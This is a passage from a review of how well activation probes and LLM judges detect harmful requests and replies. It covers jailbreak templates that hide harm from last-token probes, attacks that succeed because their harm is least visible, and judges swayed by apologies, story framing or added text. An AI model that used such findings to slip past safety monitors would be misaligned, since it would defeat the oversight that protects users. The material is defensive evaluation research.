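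To compare the activations, they used the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that approximates how later layers would transform a middle layer's activations before the model turns them into token probabilities. At four points in each reply, they took the 20 most likely tokens at each layer. A language model then judged which tokens expressed a harmful goal relevant to the prompt or a means of achieving it, without being told which copy each token came from. For a request about deceiving people, "phishing" would count as a means, while a word such as "illegal" would be counted separately as recognition of harm.

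Averaged over the middle and later layers, the copies with harmful training had slightly more such tokens: about 0.07 more per list of 20 for the smallest and largest models, and 0.11 more for the middle one. The difference also varied with the type of harm. In the largest model, the copy with harmful training had fewer tokens about cyber abuse and identity-based abuse than the other copy.

Yang and colleagues then trained both copies on harmful examples again. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that each copy complied with, averaged over three training runs.

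| Model size | No earlier harmful training, after 200 examples | Earlier harmful training, after 200 examples | No earlier harmful training, after 1,000 examples | Earlier harmful training, after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5% | 25.4% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4 billion | 32.9% | 44.8% | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 43.3% | 47.3% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

The copies with a harmful past became unsafe faster, most clearly in the 4-billion-parameter model, although that difference had disappeared by 1,000 examples. For the largest model, the gap after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between runs. The behavioural result is still easier to interpret than the token counts, and it shows that safety training can hide a difference that a little more training reveals.

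The token counts depend on the method. With the ordinary logit lens, the difference vanished for the smallest model and shrank by more than half for the other two. Human annotators confirmed that the judge was good at identifying tokens relevant to a prompt, but they didn't check its decisions about whether a token expressed a means of harm or recognition of harm. Each copy also wrote its own refusals, so a copy that tended to name the crime it was declining to help with could have more crime-related words in its activations without being any more dangerous.

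The copy first trained on harmful answers had also received twice as much training on the same prompts, so the extra training on those topics could explain some of the difference, regardless of what the answers said. A third copy, trained first on harmless answers to those prompts and then given the same safety training, would show how much of the difference comes from harmful content.

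## Do probes detect harm or only its surface signs?

A probe can work on a base model and all the models fine-tuned from it without detecting harm. Suppose every harmful training prompt is a question and every harmless one is a command. A probe that only distinguishes questions from commands would score perfectly on new prompts from the same two sources. It would also keep working after fine-tuning, because a chat model has to distinguish questions from commands too.

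A good result on each of these tests rules out one such explanation.

| Test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Test data from sources that supplied no training data | The probe recognises the style of a dataset |
| Comparison with a classifier that sees only word counts | Vocabulary alone gives the label away |
| Matched pairs that differ only in harmfulness | Topic, phrasing or length separates the groups |
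| Random labels | The probe would find a pattern in any labels |
| Calibration and thresholds checked on new data | The error rates hold only for the original data |
| Agreement with human labels | The probe reproduces the mistakes of an automated labeller |
| Intervention on the activations | The information is present but has no effect on the model |

None of these tests involves an adversary, and people can deliberately shape a model's activations to mislead a probe.

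### Probes that fail on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to harm probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to classify prompts as harmful or harmless from the last token's activations at the last layer of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using at most 500 prompts from each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

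They then tested probes on three datasets not used in training: HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on the training sources | Dolly: called harmless | HarmBench: flagged | AdvBench: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
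| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

A badly placed threshold explains only part of this. If the scores are normally distributed, flagging 41.7% of AdvBench and 14.0% of Dolly corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.73, which is poor but better than guessing. The probe in the last row was more likely to flag a harmless prompt than a harmful one.

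Wang and colleagues ran three studies to find out what the probes had learned. In the first, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from individual words or short word sequences, on the same datasets. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and mostly exceeded 95%. The comparison covers only held-out prompts from the training sources, on which the probes scored near 100%. These datasets are therefore too easy to show whether a classifier detects harm or only counts words. The result does not establish that the probes rely on word counts, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy using different cues.

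The second study is stronger evidence. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the rewritten prompts as harmless. In the third study, GPT-4o also paraphrased the rewritten prompts. The table shows the results for probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
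|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original prompts | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Cleaned prompts called harmless | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| Cleaned and paraphrased prompts called harmless | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |

The probes still flagged about three quarters of the prompts after the harmful content was removed, so they must have relied heavily on something else. Wang and colleagues take the recovery after paraphrasing as proof that the probes relied on the phrasing of the instructions. But a probe that classifies any unfamiliar prompt as harmless would show the same recovery, and the probes in the earlier test did classify most unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless. Paraphrasing the harmful prompts as well would have distinguished between the two explanations.

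The third study also tested the probes on XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40–80% of these prompts as harmful, so individual words also affected the probes' output.

The failures did not depend much on how the researchers built the probes. Probes on activations from the first, middle and last layers all did poorly on AdvBench. On cleaned prompts, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the original classifier. Probes on three base models flagged 33–47% of AdvBench, compared with 34–43% for the instruction-tuned versions. This fits the evidence that tuning changes the harmfulness signal less than it changes a model's replies.

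#### The same models, asked directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models whether each prompt was safe, without giving them any examples (zero-shot classification). The models correctly classified at least 99.8% of the prompts in Alpaca and Dolly and at least 96.5% of those in AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes do not use this understanding.

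The comparison is fair as a test on new data, because the prompted models had no probe training from which to learn the datasets' quirks. But the published zero-shot results cover only the original prompts, so they do not show whether the prompted models would have passed the tests with cleaned prompts and alarming words.

The zero-shot result also weakens the pessimistic reading of the probe results. A model computes its written answer from its activations, so once the prompt includes the question, those activations must contain the information needed to answer it. Probes usually read activations from prompts that don't include the question, and those activations may lack some of that information.

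### Better training data

The best reply to *False Sense of Security* is that the training data caused the probes' failures. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are mostly questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench are mostly commands. The probes could separate their training prompts by phrasing alone, and a probe that did so would classify a harmful command as harmless.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tests probes on three models, including the same Llama 3.1 8B. These probes also use only the last token of the prompt, but they were trained on a different collection of harmful and harmless requests. Across the three models, they detected 99.2–99.8% of AdvBench and 96.2–100.0% of HarmBench. The activations therefore contain enough information to recognise these requests, although the Llama probe also flagged 23% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

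Training on many sources helps but doesn't remove the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Fomin trained linear probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

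Several datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so identifying a prompt's dataset was enough to label it correctly. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations with 96.6% accuracy. The gap also appeared on datasets with both kinds of prompt. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

An AUROC of 0.912 is still high, but it pools the results for all the datasets. When HarmBench was left out of training, the standard Llama probe correctly classified only 43% of it. Moving the probe to another token raised this to 65%. A developer can't assume that a good pooled score will hold for a new dataset.

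#### Do probes beat word counts?

Tsatsos also compared the base-model probes with text-only classifiers on XSTest. The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUROC of 0.728. Prompt length alone scored 0.508. The probes scored about 0.9 and beat the text-only classifier on every group of held-out prompts.

On OR-Bench, the margin fell to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B, and the probes wrongly flagged many harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes therefore detect something beyond vocabulary, but how much depends on the model and the test.

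#### Pairs that differ only in harm

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, give the most systematic evidence in favour of probes. They built six datasets of minimal pairs, in which two examples are identical except for the words that decide the label. In one harm pair, someone asks which home printer produces passable twenty-pound notes, and in the harmless version the notes are stage money. When a word kept appearing under only one label, they used it under the other label in later pairs.

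Researchers trained probes on 20 base models, using between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as 1 minus the AUROC, so random guessing gives an error of 0.5. With plenty of labels, error fell steadily with model size on all six tasks, which included detecting harmful requests both on their own and inside jailbreak templates. A probe that only detected particular words would probably gain little from a larger model.

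For a model with $N$ billion parameters and $D$ labels, the error approximately follows

$$E(N,D)=E_\infty(N)+\left(0.5-E_\infty(N)\right)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt{N}},\qquad E_\infty(N)=A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E_\infty(N)$ is the error that remains no matter how many labels the probe is trained on. For telling true statements from false ones, Qwen2.5 models had $A=0.15$, $\alpha=0.22$ and $B=3{,}400$. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these values give an AUROC of about 0.62 with 500 labels and 0.90 with a million. Wu and Wei also found that probes reached nearly perfect scores on some public safety datasets with only 32 labels, and that a word-count classifier could predict the labels of many public datasets.

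If harm is similar to truth in this respect, a probe trained on a few hundred public examples will learn the easy shortcut long before the harder distinction. That would explain the results of Wang and colleagues without implying that all probes are superficial. However, success on the matched harm pairs does not replace a test on new sources. Anthropic's Claude wrote both versions of each request, and the test pairs came from the same process, so a probe could have learned Claude's habits in writing the harmless versions.

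### Signs of harm before the last token

Doda's probes detected plain harmful requests well but often missed the same requests inside jailbreak templates. The table shows the share of prompts that these probes and a second detector flagged. The second detector uses the activations of all the tokens in the user's message.

| Model | Plain harmful: last token | Jailbreaks: last token | Jailbreaks: all tokens | Harmless XSTest: last token | Harmless XSTest: all tokens |
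|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also flag more harmless prompts. A larger probe did not reliably help. Each probe first compresses the activations to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 improved detection by six percentage points for Llama and one for Mistral, but lowered it by eight for OLMo.

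Doda then checked how much of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts the probes could use. Only 2.4–3.5% of the difference's squared length lay in the 64 dimensions a probe uses. A random direction in the full 4,096-dimensional space would average 1.6%, so the probes could detect almost none of the difference.

Doda applied the same probes to earlier tokens in the jailbreaks the probes had missed. In all 279 where Doda could locate the original harmful request, the probes gave high scores within it. Doda concludes that the evidence of harm is visible earlier in the prompt but no longer at the last token.

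The high scores are limited evidence of harm, because flagging every prompt that had a token scoring above the threshold caught all the jailbreaks but also all the harmless XSTest prompts. For Llama, the highest token score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, while the last token's score averaged 0.229. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores on other tokens may mean little.

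The all-token detector looks at how the activations change over the prompt. It uses two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as a series of switches between a few unobserved states. Doda fitted one to plain harmful prompts and the other to harmless ones. If $z_1,\dots,z_T$ are the compressed activations of the $T$ tokens, the score is

$$s=\frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T})-\log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\right]$$

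This detector caught between 90% and 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes missed, and it had fewer false positives on XSTest. But XSTest prompts are short and contain no jailbreak templates. The tests included no harmless requests inside the same templates, so they can't show whether the detector responded to the harmful request or to the template around it. Doda presents the detector as a diagnostic tool and leaves tests that control for length to future work.

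### Predicting intent and predicting outcome

A probe trained on labelled prompts estimates intent, meaning whether a prompt asks for something harmful. The outcome, meaning whether the reply is harmful, also depends on the model that answers.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. In the source datasets, 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the 41,944 replies were harmful. Prompt and reply labels agreed in 50.5% of cases, and Cohen's kappa was 0.06, barely above the 0 expected by chance. Some of the disagreement comes from the labels, because two of the four prompt sources use "malicious" to mean a prompt injection, which need not ask for anything harmful.

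Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 produced a harmful reply from at least one model. Exactly one model failed on 159 of these, and all seven failed on only 18. No score based on the prompt alone could predict these outcomes correctly for every model.

A language model labelled the replies, so Mishra and colleagues had two people check 1,050 of them. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66, and the model agreed with them at 0.83 and 0.67, so its labels were about as close to human judgment as the two people were to each other. But one person marked 161 replies harmful and the other only 103, so a probe that matched one person's labels perfectly would still have errors when scored against the other's.

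#### When the score ranks attacks backwards

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether a harm score can predict which jailbreaks will succeed. They introduced a method called Active Attention Probing. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, and its weights show how much one token draws on another. The method inserts three learned vectors near the start of the input, always in the same place, and measures how much attention the last token pays to them:

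$$z_{\ell,h}=\sum_{j\in P}A^{\ell,h}_{qj}$$

Here $P$ contains the positions of the inserted vectors, $q$ is the last position, and $A^{\ell,h}_{qj}$ is the attention weight from $q$ to $j$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. A classifier trained on prompts labelled for harm turns these values into a score. Without a fixed position, a jailbreak template would change both the prompt and where the measurement is taken.

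One experiment used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each written both plainly and inside a jailbreak template. With Llama 3.1 8B, the templates raised the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful reply from 5% to 27%. The score still measured intent fairly well, although the templates lowered its AUROC for distinguishing harmful and harmless requests from 0.936 to 0.803.

Among the harmful requests in templates, however, the AUROC for predicting success was 0.220, meaning that the failed attack had the higher harm score in 78% of comparisons between a failed attack and a successful one. A filter set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts blocked 31 of the 73 attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. The filter was still better than blocking prompts at random.

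A plausible explanation for this reversal is that a safety-trained model tends to refuse requests it represents as clearly harmful, so the attacks that succeed are often those whose harm is least visible in its internal signals. Luo and colleagues suggest that templates weaken the features a harm score relies on and separately change whether the model complies, but they have not established the cause.

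Active Attention Probing uses attention weights, so the result may not apply to every activation probe. Several other internal signals, including refusal logits, showed the same reversal, with AUROCs from 0.145 to 0.248. Across seven stronger attack methods on Llama, the AUROC ranged from 0.19 to 0.48. Mistral complied with 68% of the harmful requests even without a template, and the score calculated from its own attention predicted its outcomes at close to chance.

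A classifier using the same internal features worked much better when trained on whether Llama's reply was harmful instead of on intent. Its AUROC was 0.930 on harmful requests in templates, 0.875 on a type of template absent from its training data, and 0.725 on WildJailbreak, where a word-count classifier scored 0.651.

To check the 0.930, Luo and colleagues shuffled the outcome labels and retrained the classifier. The average AUROC was then 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.072, so 0.930 is far above what chance would produce, although 0.60 would not have been surprising. Hewitt and Liang used a stricter test in 2019, giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe that does nearly as well on those labels as on real ones may be memorising words.

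The outcome labels are a weaker point because no one checked them by hand and the two judges disagreed. Llama Guard labeled 27 attacks as successful, while a Qwen judge labeled 14. The harm score's AUROC for predicting success was 0.220 with either judge's labels, but the outcome-trained classifier's AUROC fell to 0.883 with the Qwen labels.

Measuring intent is still useful if a company wants to know which users are seeking dangerous help. But a filter meant to prevent harmful replies needs labels for what the company's own model writes.

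### Scores and thresholds on new data

Tsatsos's thresholds did not carry over to new prompts, and Luo and colleagues had the same problem with their harm score. They tested it on several kinds of prompt it had not been trained on, checking only whether it detected harmful intent.

| Test prompts | AUROC | ECE | F1 at the original threshold | F1 at a threshold chosen on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
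| BeaverTails, the training source | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

Choosing a new threshold required labels for some of the new prompts. The researchers also tried Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to convert scores into better-calibrated probabilities, and they fitted the curve on BeaverTails prompts alone. This raised the F1 on WildJailbreak to 0.667, close to the best any threshold could achieve (0.678). But the same correction made calibration worse on prompts translated out of English and back, raising the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.171.

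The researchers also encoded prompts as strings of unfamiliar characters. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89. When they encoded the harmless ones too, it fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, so the earlier result reflected the encoding rather than the harm. Any test that changes only the harmful examples can make detection look robust for the same reason.

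### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can pass every test so far by reading information that has no influence on the model's behaviour. Suppose a harmful prompt has activations (3, 3, 1), a harmless one has (1, 1, 1), and the later layers produce a refusal whenever the first and third numbers sum to more than 3. A probe on the second number separates the two prompts, but setting that number to zero would not change the model's reply to either.

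For this reason, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) separately measures how well a linear probe can recognise harmful prompts from one component's output and how far the resulting activations support a refusal. Harmful fine-tuning can make a model refuse less even when probes can still recognise harmful prompts. After such fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues' coding models complied with nearly every harmful request, but new probes still recognised the requests.

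A probe can work as a filter even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, as long as the probe continues to detect harm. But if someone treats the probe's score as evidence of what the model will do, they need to show that the model uses that information, through a steering test with a random direction as a control.

Steering can't show that a direction is a good detector, either. In the example, adding 2 to the third number makes the model refuse the harmless prompt, so that number affects refusal. But it is 1 for both prompts, so a probe that used only that number could do no better than guess. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar separation in real models, where its probe on the first few tokens of a reply detects harmful replies through a different subspace from the one that refusal steering changes. A direction chosen because it produces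 refusals therefore still needs testing on labelled text before anyone uses it to detect harm.

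## How reliable are prompted LLM judges?

Testing a probe requires labelled text, and people rarely write all the labels. Researchers often have a judge model label the replies, as Luo and colleagues did when they trained a classifier to predict which jailbreaks would succeed. A judge's mistakes make it a worse alternative to a probe, and they also end up in the data that researchers use to train and test probes.

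### How a judge works and how researchers check it

To build a prompted judge, an engineer writes a policy or rubric, adds the text to judge (usually the user's prompt as well as the reply) and specifies the form of the verdict. A program then reads the verdict or, for a finer score, the probability of a verdict token. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to answer six yes-or-no questions about each reply and give a one-line reason for each answer. The questions were whether the reply was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, explained the model's decision, gave warnings and took account of the user's culture.

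The usual check is to have people label a sample of the same texts and count how often the judge agrees with them. Raw agreement is misleading when most replies are safe. If 95 of 100 replies are safe, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people assigned labels independently of each other, each at their current rates. For the judge that approves everything, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

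Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same problem without human labels when they tested whether judges kept their verdicts after translation into five languages. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, the safety verdicts of one judge, Command-A, matched across languages 98.7% of the time. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for several sets of labels, was only 0.09, because nearly all the verdicts were the same. On prompts about violence and crime, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched less often (94.7%) but had an alpha of 0.80. Across judges, alphas for safety verdicts were generally higher on violence (0.37 to 0.80) than on regulated advice (0.09 to 0.58). But alpha is unstable when one label dominates, so a low value doesn't prove that a judge is inconsistent.

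### Style, apologies and order

The style of a reply can change a judge's verdict even if the content stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 replies from a public dataset, half of them harmful according to a majority of three annotators. They had a language model rewrite each reply as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. People's labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows how four judges did on the originals and on the stories.

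| Judge | Harmful replies missed: original | Harmful replies missed: story | Harmless replies flagged: original | Harmless replies flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage is based on 50 replies, so the HarmBench classifier's increase of 24 points is 12 replies. The first three judges missed more harm but also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the effect is a greater tendency to answer "safe", not a weaker ability to tell harmful replies from safe ones. All four judges are models fine-tuned to classify safety, so the study is only indirect evidence about prompted judges. People can also manipulate judges by adding text to a reply that pushes the verdict towards "safe".

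*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general models as prompted judges, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Each judge compared two replies and chose the safer one or called a tie. In one test, the second reply was a copy of the first with an apology added at the start and any harmful content left in place, so the right answer was always a tie. Nine judges favoured the apologetic copy by at least 39 percentage points (its wins minus its losses). GPT-4 Turbo favoured it by 97 points, while Command R preferred the original by 49. Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned coding models produced similar replies, often beginning a refusal and then supplying the harmful content.

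The second test compared replies from different models, as a developer would when deciding which model is safer. Adding an apology to all of one model's replies raised its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the replies moved win rates by up to 29 points. The order effect is easier to deal with, because it doesn't arise when a judge sees one reply at a time, and running each comparison in both orders cancels much of it.

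The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 62–71% of cases. Some of the disagreement may be because the annotators had a detailed rubric and training that the judges did not. Judges that agreed more with the annotators weren't reliably less affected by apologies and presentation order. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most safe replies in a human-labelled test set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will score well. Probes that learn a dataset's phrasing pass easy tests for the same reason.

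Some judges also gave inconsistent verdicts when the test was repeated. Even with sampling turned off, GPT-4 Turbo's verdict changed on 5.7% of pairs, although the models' overall win rates moved by less than one percentage point. Taking the majority vote of three judges chosen partly for their opposite order preferences reduced the effects of wording and order, but apologies and order still influenced the result.

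### Judging the results of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for judges. The researchers used five attack methods to send 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. On a balanced subset of 2,746 replies, four judges were often close to the 50% accuracy of guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack, so changing its threshold wouldn't have helped much.

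These figures come from hard cases, because people labelled only replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept the harmless replies that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. Accuracy over all the replies would probably have been much higher. The labelling rule also counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not work, so a judge with a narrower definition would label some replies differently for that reason alone. As in *Know Thy Judge*, the judges were fine-tuned classifiers.

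Still, the flagged replies are the ones researchers report as successful attacks. The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies and 5,205 harmless ones among those StrongREJECT flagged, but swaps their percentages. If the counts are right, nearly four in five flags were false alarms.

False alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate most when the attack makes many attempts. One method, Best-of-N, generates up to 10,000 replies to randomly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

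### When judges agree with each other

Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were 51–59% accurate overall, but only 17–30% accurate on replies that all the other judges got wrong.

Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, found a similar pattern with prompted judges. Pairs of students ranked the harmfulness of three small models' replies to 984 prompts, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B ranked the same replies by the same criteria. Rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.70–0.79 between the judges but only 0.53–0.60 between the judges and the students. The students also found more of the replies harmful than the judges did, so relying on these judges would have made the small models look safer.

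People don't fully agree about harm either. Two experts ranked replies to 85 of the prompts, and their overlap with the students was 0.66. Sonnet's overlap with the students on those prompts was about the same, at 0.67. Its overlap with the experts was lower, at 0.57, and the other two judges' overlaps with the experts were 0.50 and 0.44.

Newer judges have not solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose between replies in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Their average accuracy was 71%, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.60. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information is roughly

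$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

which gives 1.4 for these three. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than a single judge was on average. Five small open-weight models had a lower average accuracy (65%) but a less correlated set of errors, and their majority vote reached 69%.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of the correlation, because good judges would all appear to make the same mistake on a mislabelled pair. The judges would then be better than their scores suggest, but their agreement would not show whether the label or the judges were wrong.

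### Judging fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model can make it produce replies that the judge was not built to assess. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on harmless tasks. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen models often answered safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The share of replies it flagged rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers recommend reporting the replies' perplexity under a separate model alongside any safety score, which is a better use of perplexity than measuring harm directly.

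Steering can cause the same error, because a large change to the activations may make a model write nonsense. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) therefore counts only replies that pass an automatic coherence check and reports the share that pass. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) adds a second judge to check whether a reply carries out the harmful request.

The choice of test prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of BeaverTails prompts, even though Llama Guard judged the responses to both.

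One fine-tuned model is a small sample, even when the judge and prompts stay the same. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B five times on the same general-purpose data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the model fulfilled 73% of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests in one run and 82% in another. Because the judge stayed the same, this difference of about 40 requests reflects randomness in training and in the replies. A team that trained only one model could mistake such a difference for the effect of a safety method.

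### The case for judges

A company can change a judge's policy in minutes by editing the instructions, whereas a probe needs new labelled examples. A judge can also evaluate a reply together with the request and the policy, so it can accept a lock-picking guide in a locksmiths' training tool but reject it in a chat about a neighbour's house.

Written reasons help engineers find out why judges disagree. In the comparison of six judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most replies that gave regulated advice as unsafe, while the others mostly did not. The reason it gave was that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The disagreement is about policy, and one more sentence in the instructions might settle it. Although a judge's stated reason may not be the real cause of its verdict, a probe gives only a score.

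Judges have also agreed closely with people in some studies. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge and a person who hadn't seen its labels each marked which of 185 replies complied unsafely, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.86. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two judges with three people on 80 examples, and the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

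A judge can agree closely with human labels and still make errors that mostly go one way. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed at most 5% of the cases a person had labelled unsafe, but 31% to 50% of its flags were false alarms. The judge would be useful for choosing which replies a person should review, but counting its flags alone would greatly overstate how often the models were unsafe.

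### Circular validation

Suppose people would label 100 of 1,000 replies harmful. An LLM judge flags 80 of those 100 and none of the harmless replies. Researchers use the judge's labels to train and test two probes. Probe A reproduces those labels exactly, and probe B flags all 100 harmful replies.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught, by the judge's labels | 100% | 100% |
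| Flags that are correct, by the judge's labels | 100% | 80% |
| Harmful replies caught, by people's labels | 80% | 100% |
| Flags that are correct, by people's labels | 100% | 100% |

Researchers who evaluated the probes against the judge's labels would choose probe A over probe B, because A matches the judge perfectly and B appears to raise 20 false alarms. But by human standards B makes no errors, while A misses the same 20% of harmful replies that the judge misses.

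A judge may consistently miss a particular kind of harmful reply, such as instructions written as a story, and a probe trained on the judge's labels can then learn that stories are harmless. Training on many examples could average out some random misses, but not consistent ones like these. The choice of judge also affects test results. Luo and colleagues' classifier scored lower when a different judge supplied the test labels.

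According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections. The paper instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version, if the judge flags a share $q$ of all replies, the true share of harmful replies is

$$h=\frac{q-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

where FPR is the judge's false positive rate and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful replies it catches. In the example, $q$ is 0.08, TPR is 0.8 and FPR is 0, so $h$ is 0.10, which is correct. Researchers need human labels to estimate the two error rates, and the rates may change with a new model or attack. The formula also corrects only the total. It can't identify the 20 replies that the judge missed, so it can't repair a probe's training labels.

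Finding those replies requires people to read some that the judge did not flag. In the example, 20 of the 920 unflagged replies are harmful, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two. Reading only the replies on which the judge and the probe disagree would take less time, but it would not find harmful replies that both miss.

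## How do internal scores compare with prompted judges and guard models?

If a probe scores 90% on a safety benchmark and a guard model scores 80%, the probe may be better at detecting harm, or it may have an advantage because it was trained on examples from that benchmark or uses the activations of a much larger model. A fair comparison would give both evaluators the same labelled data, underlying model and amount of compute. The four studies with the most direct comparisons each leave at least one of these unequal.

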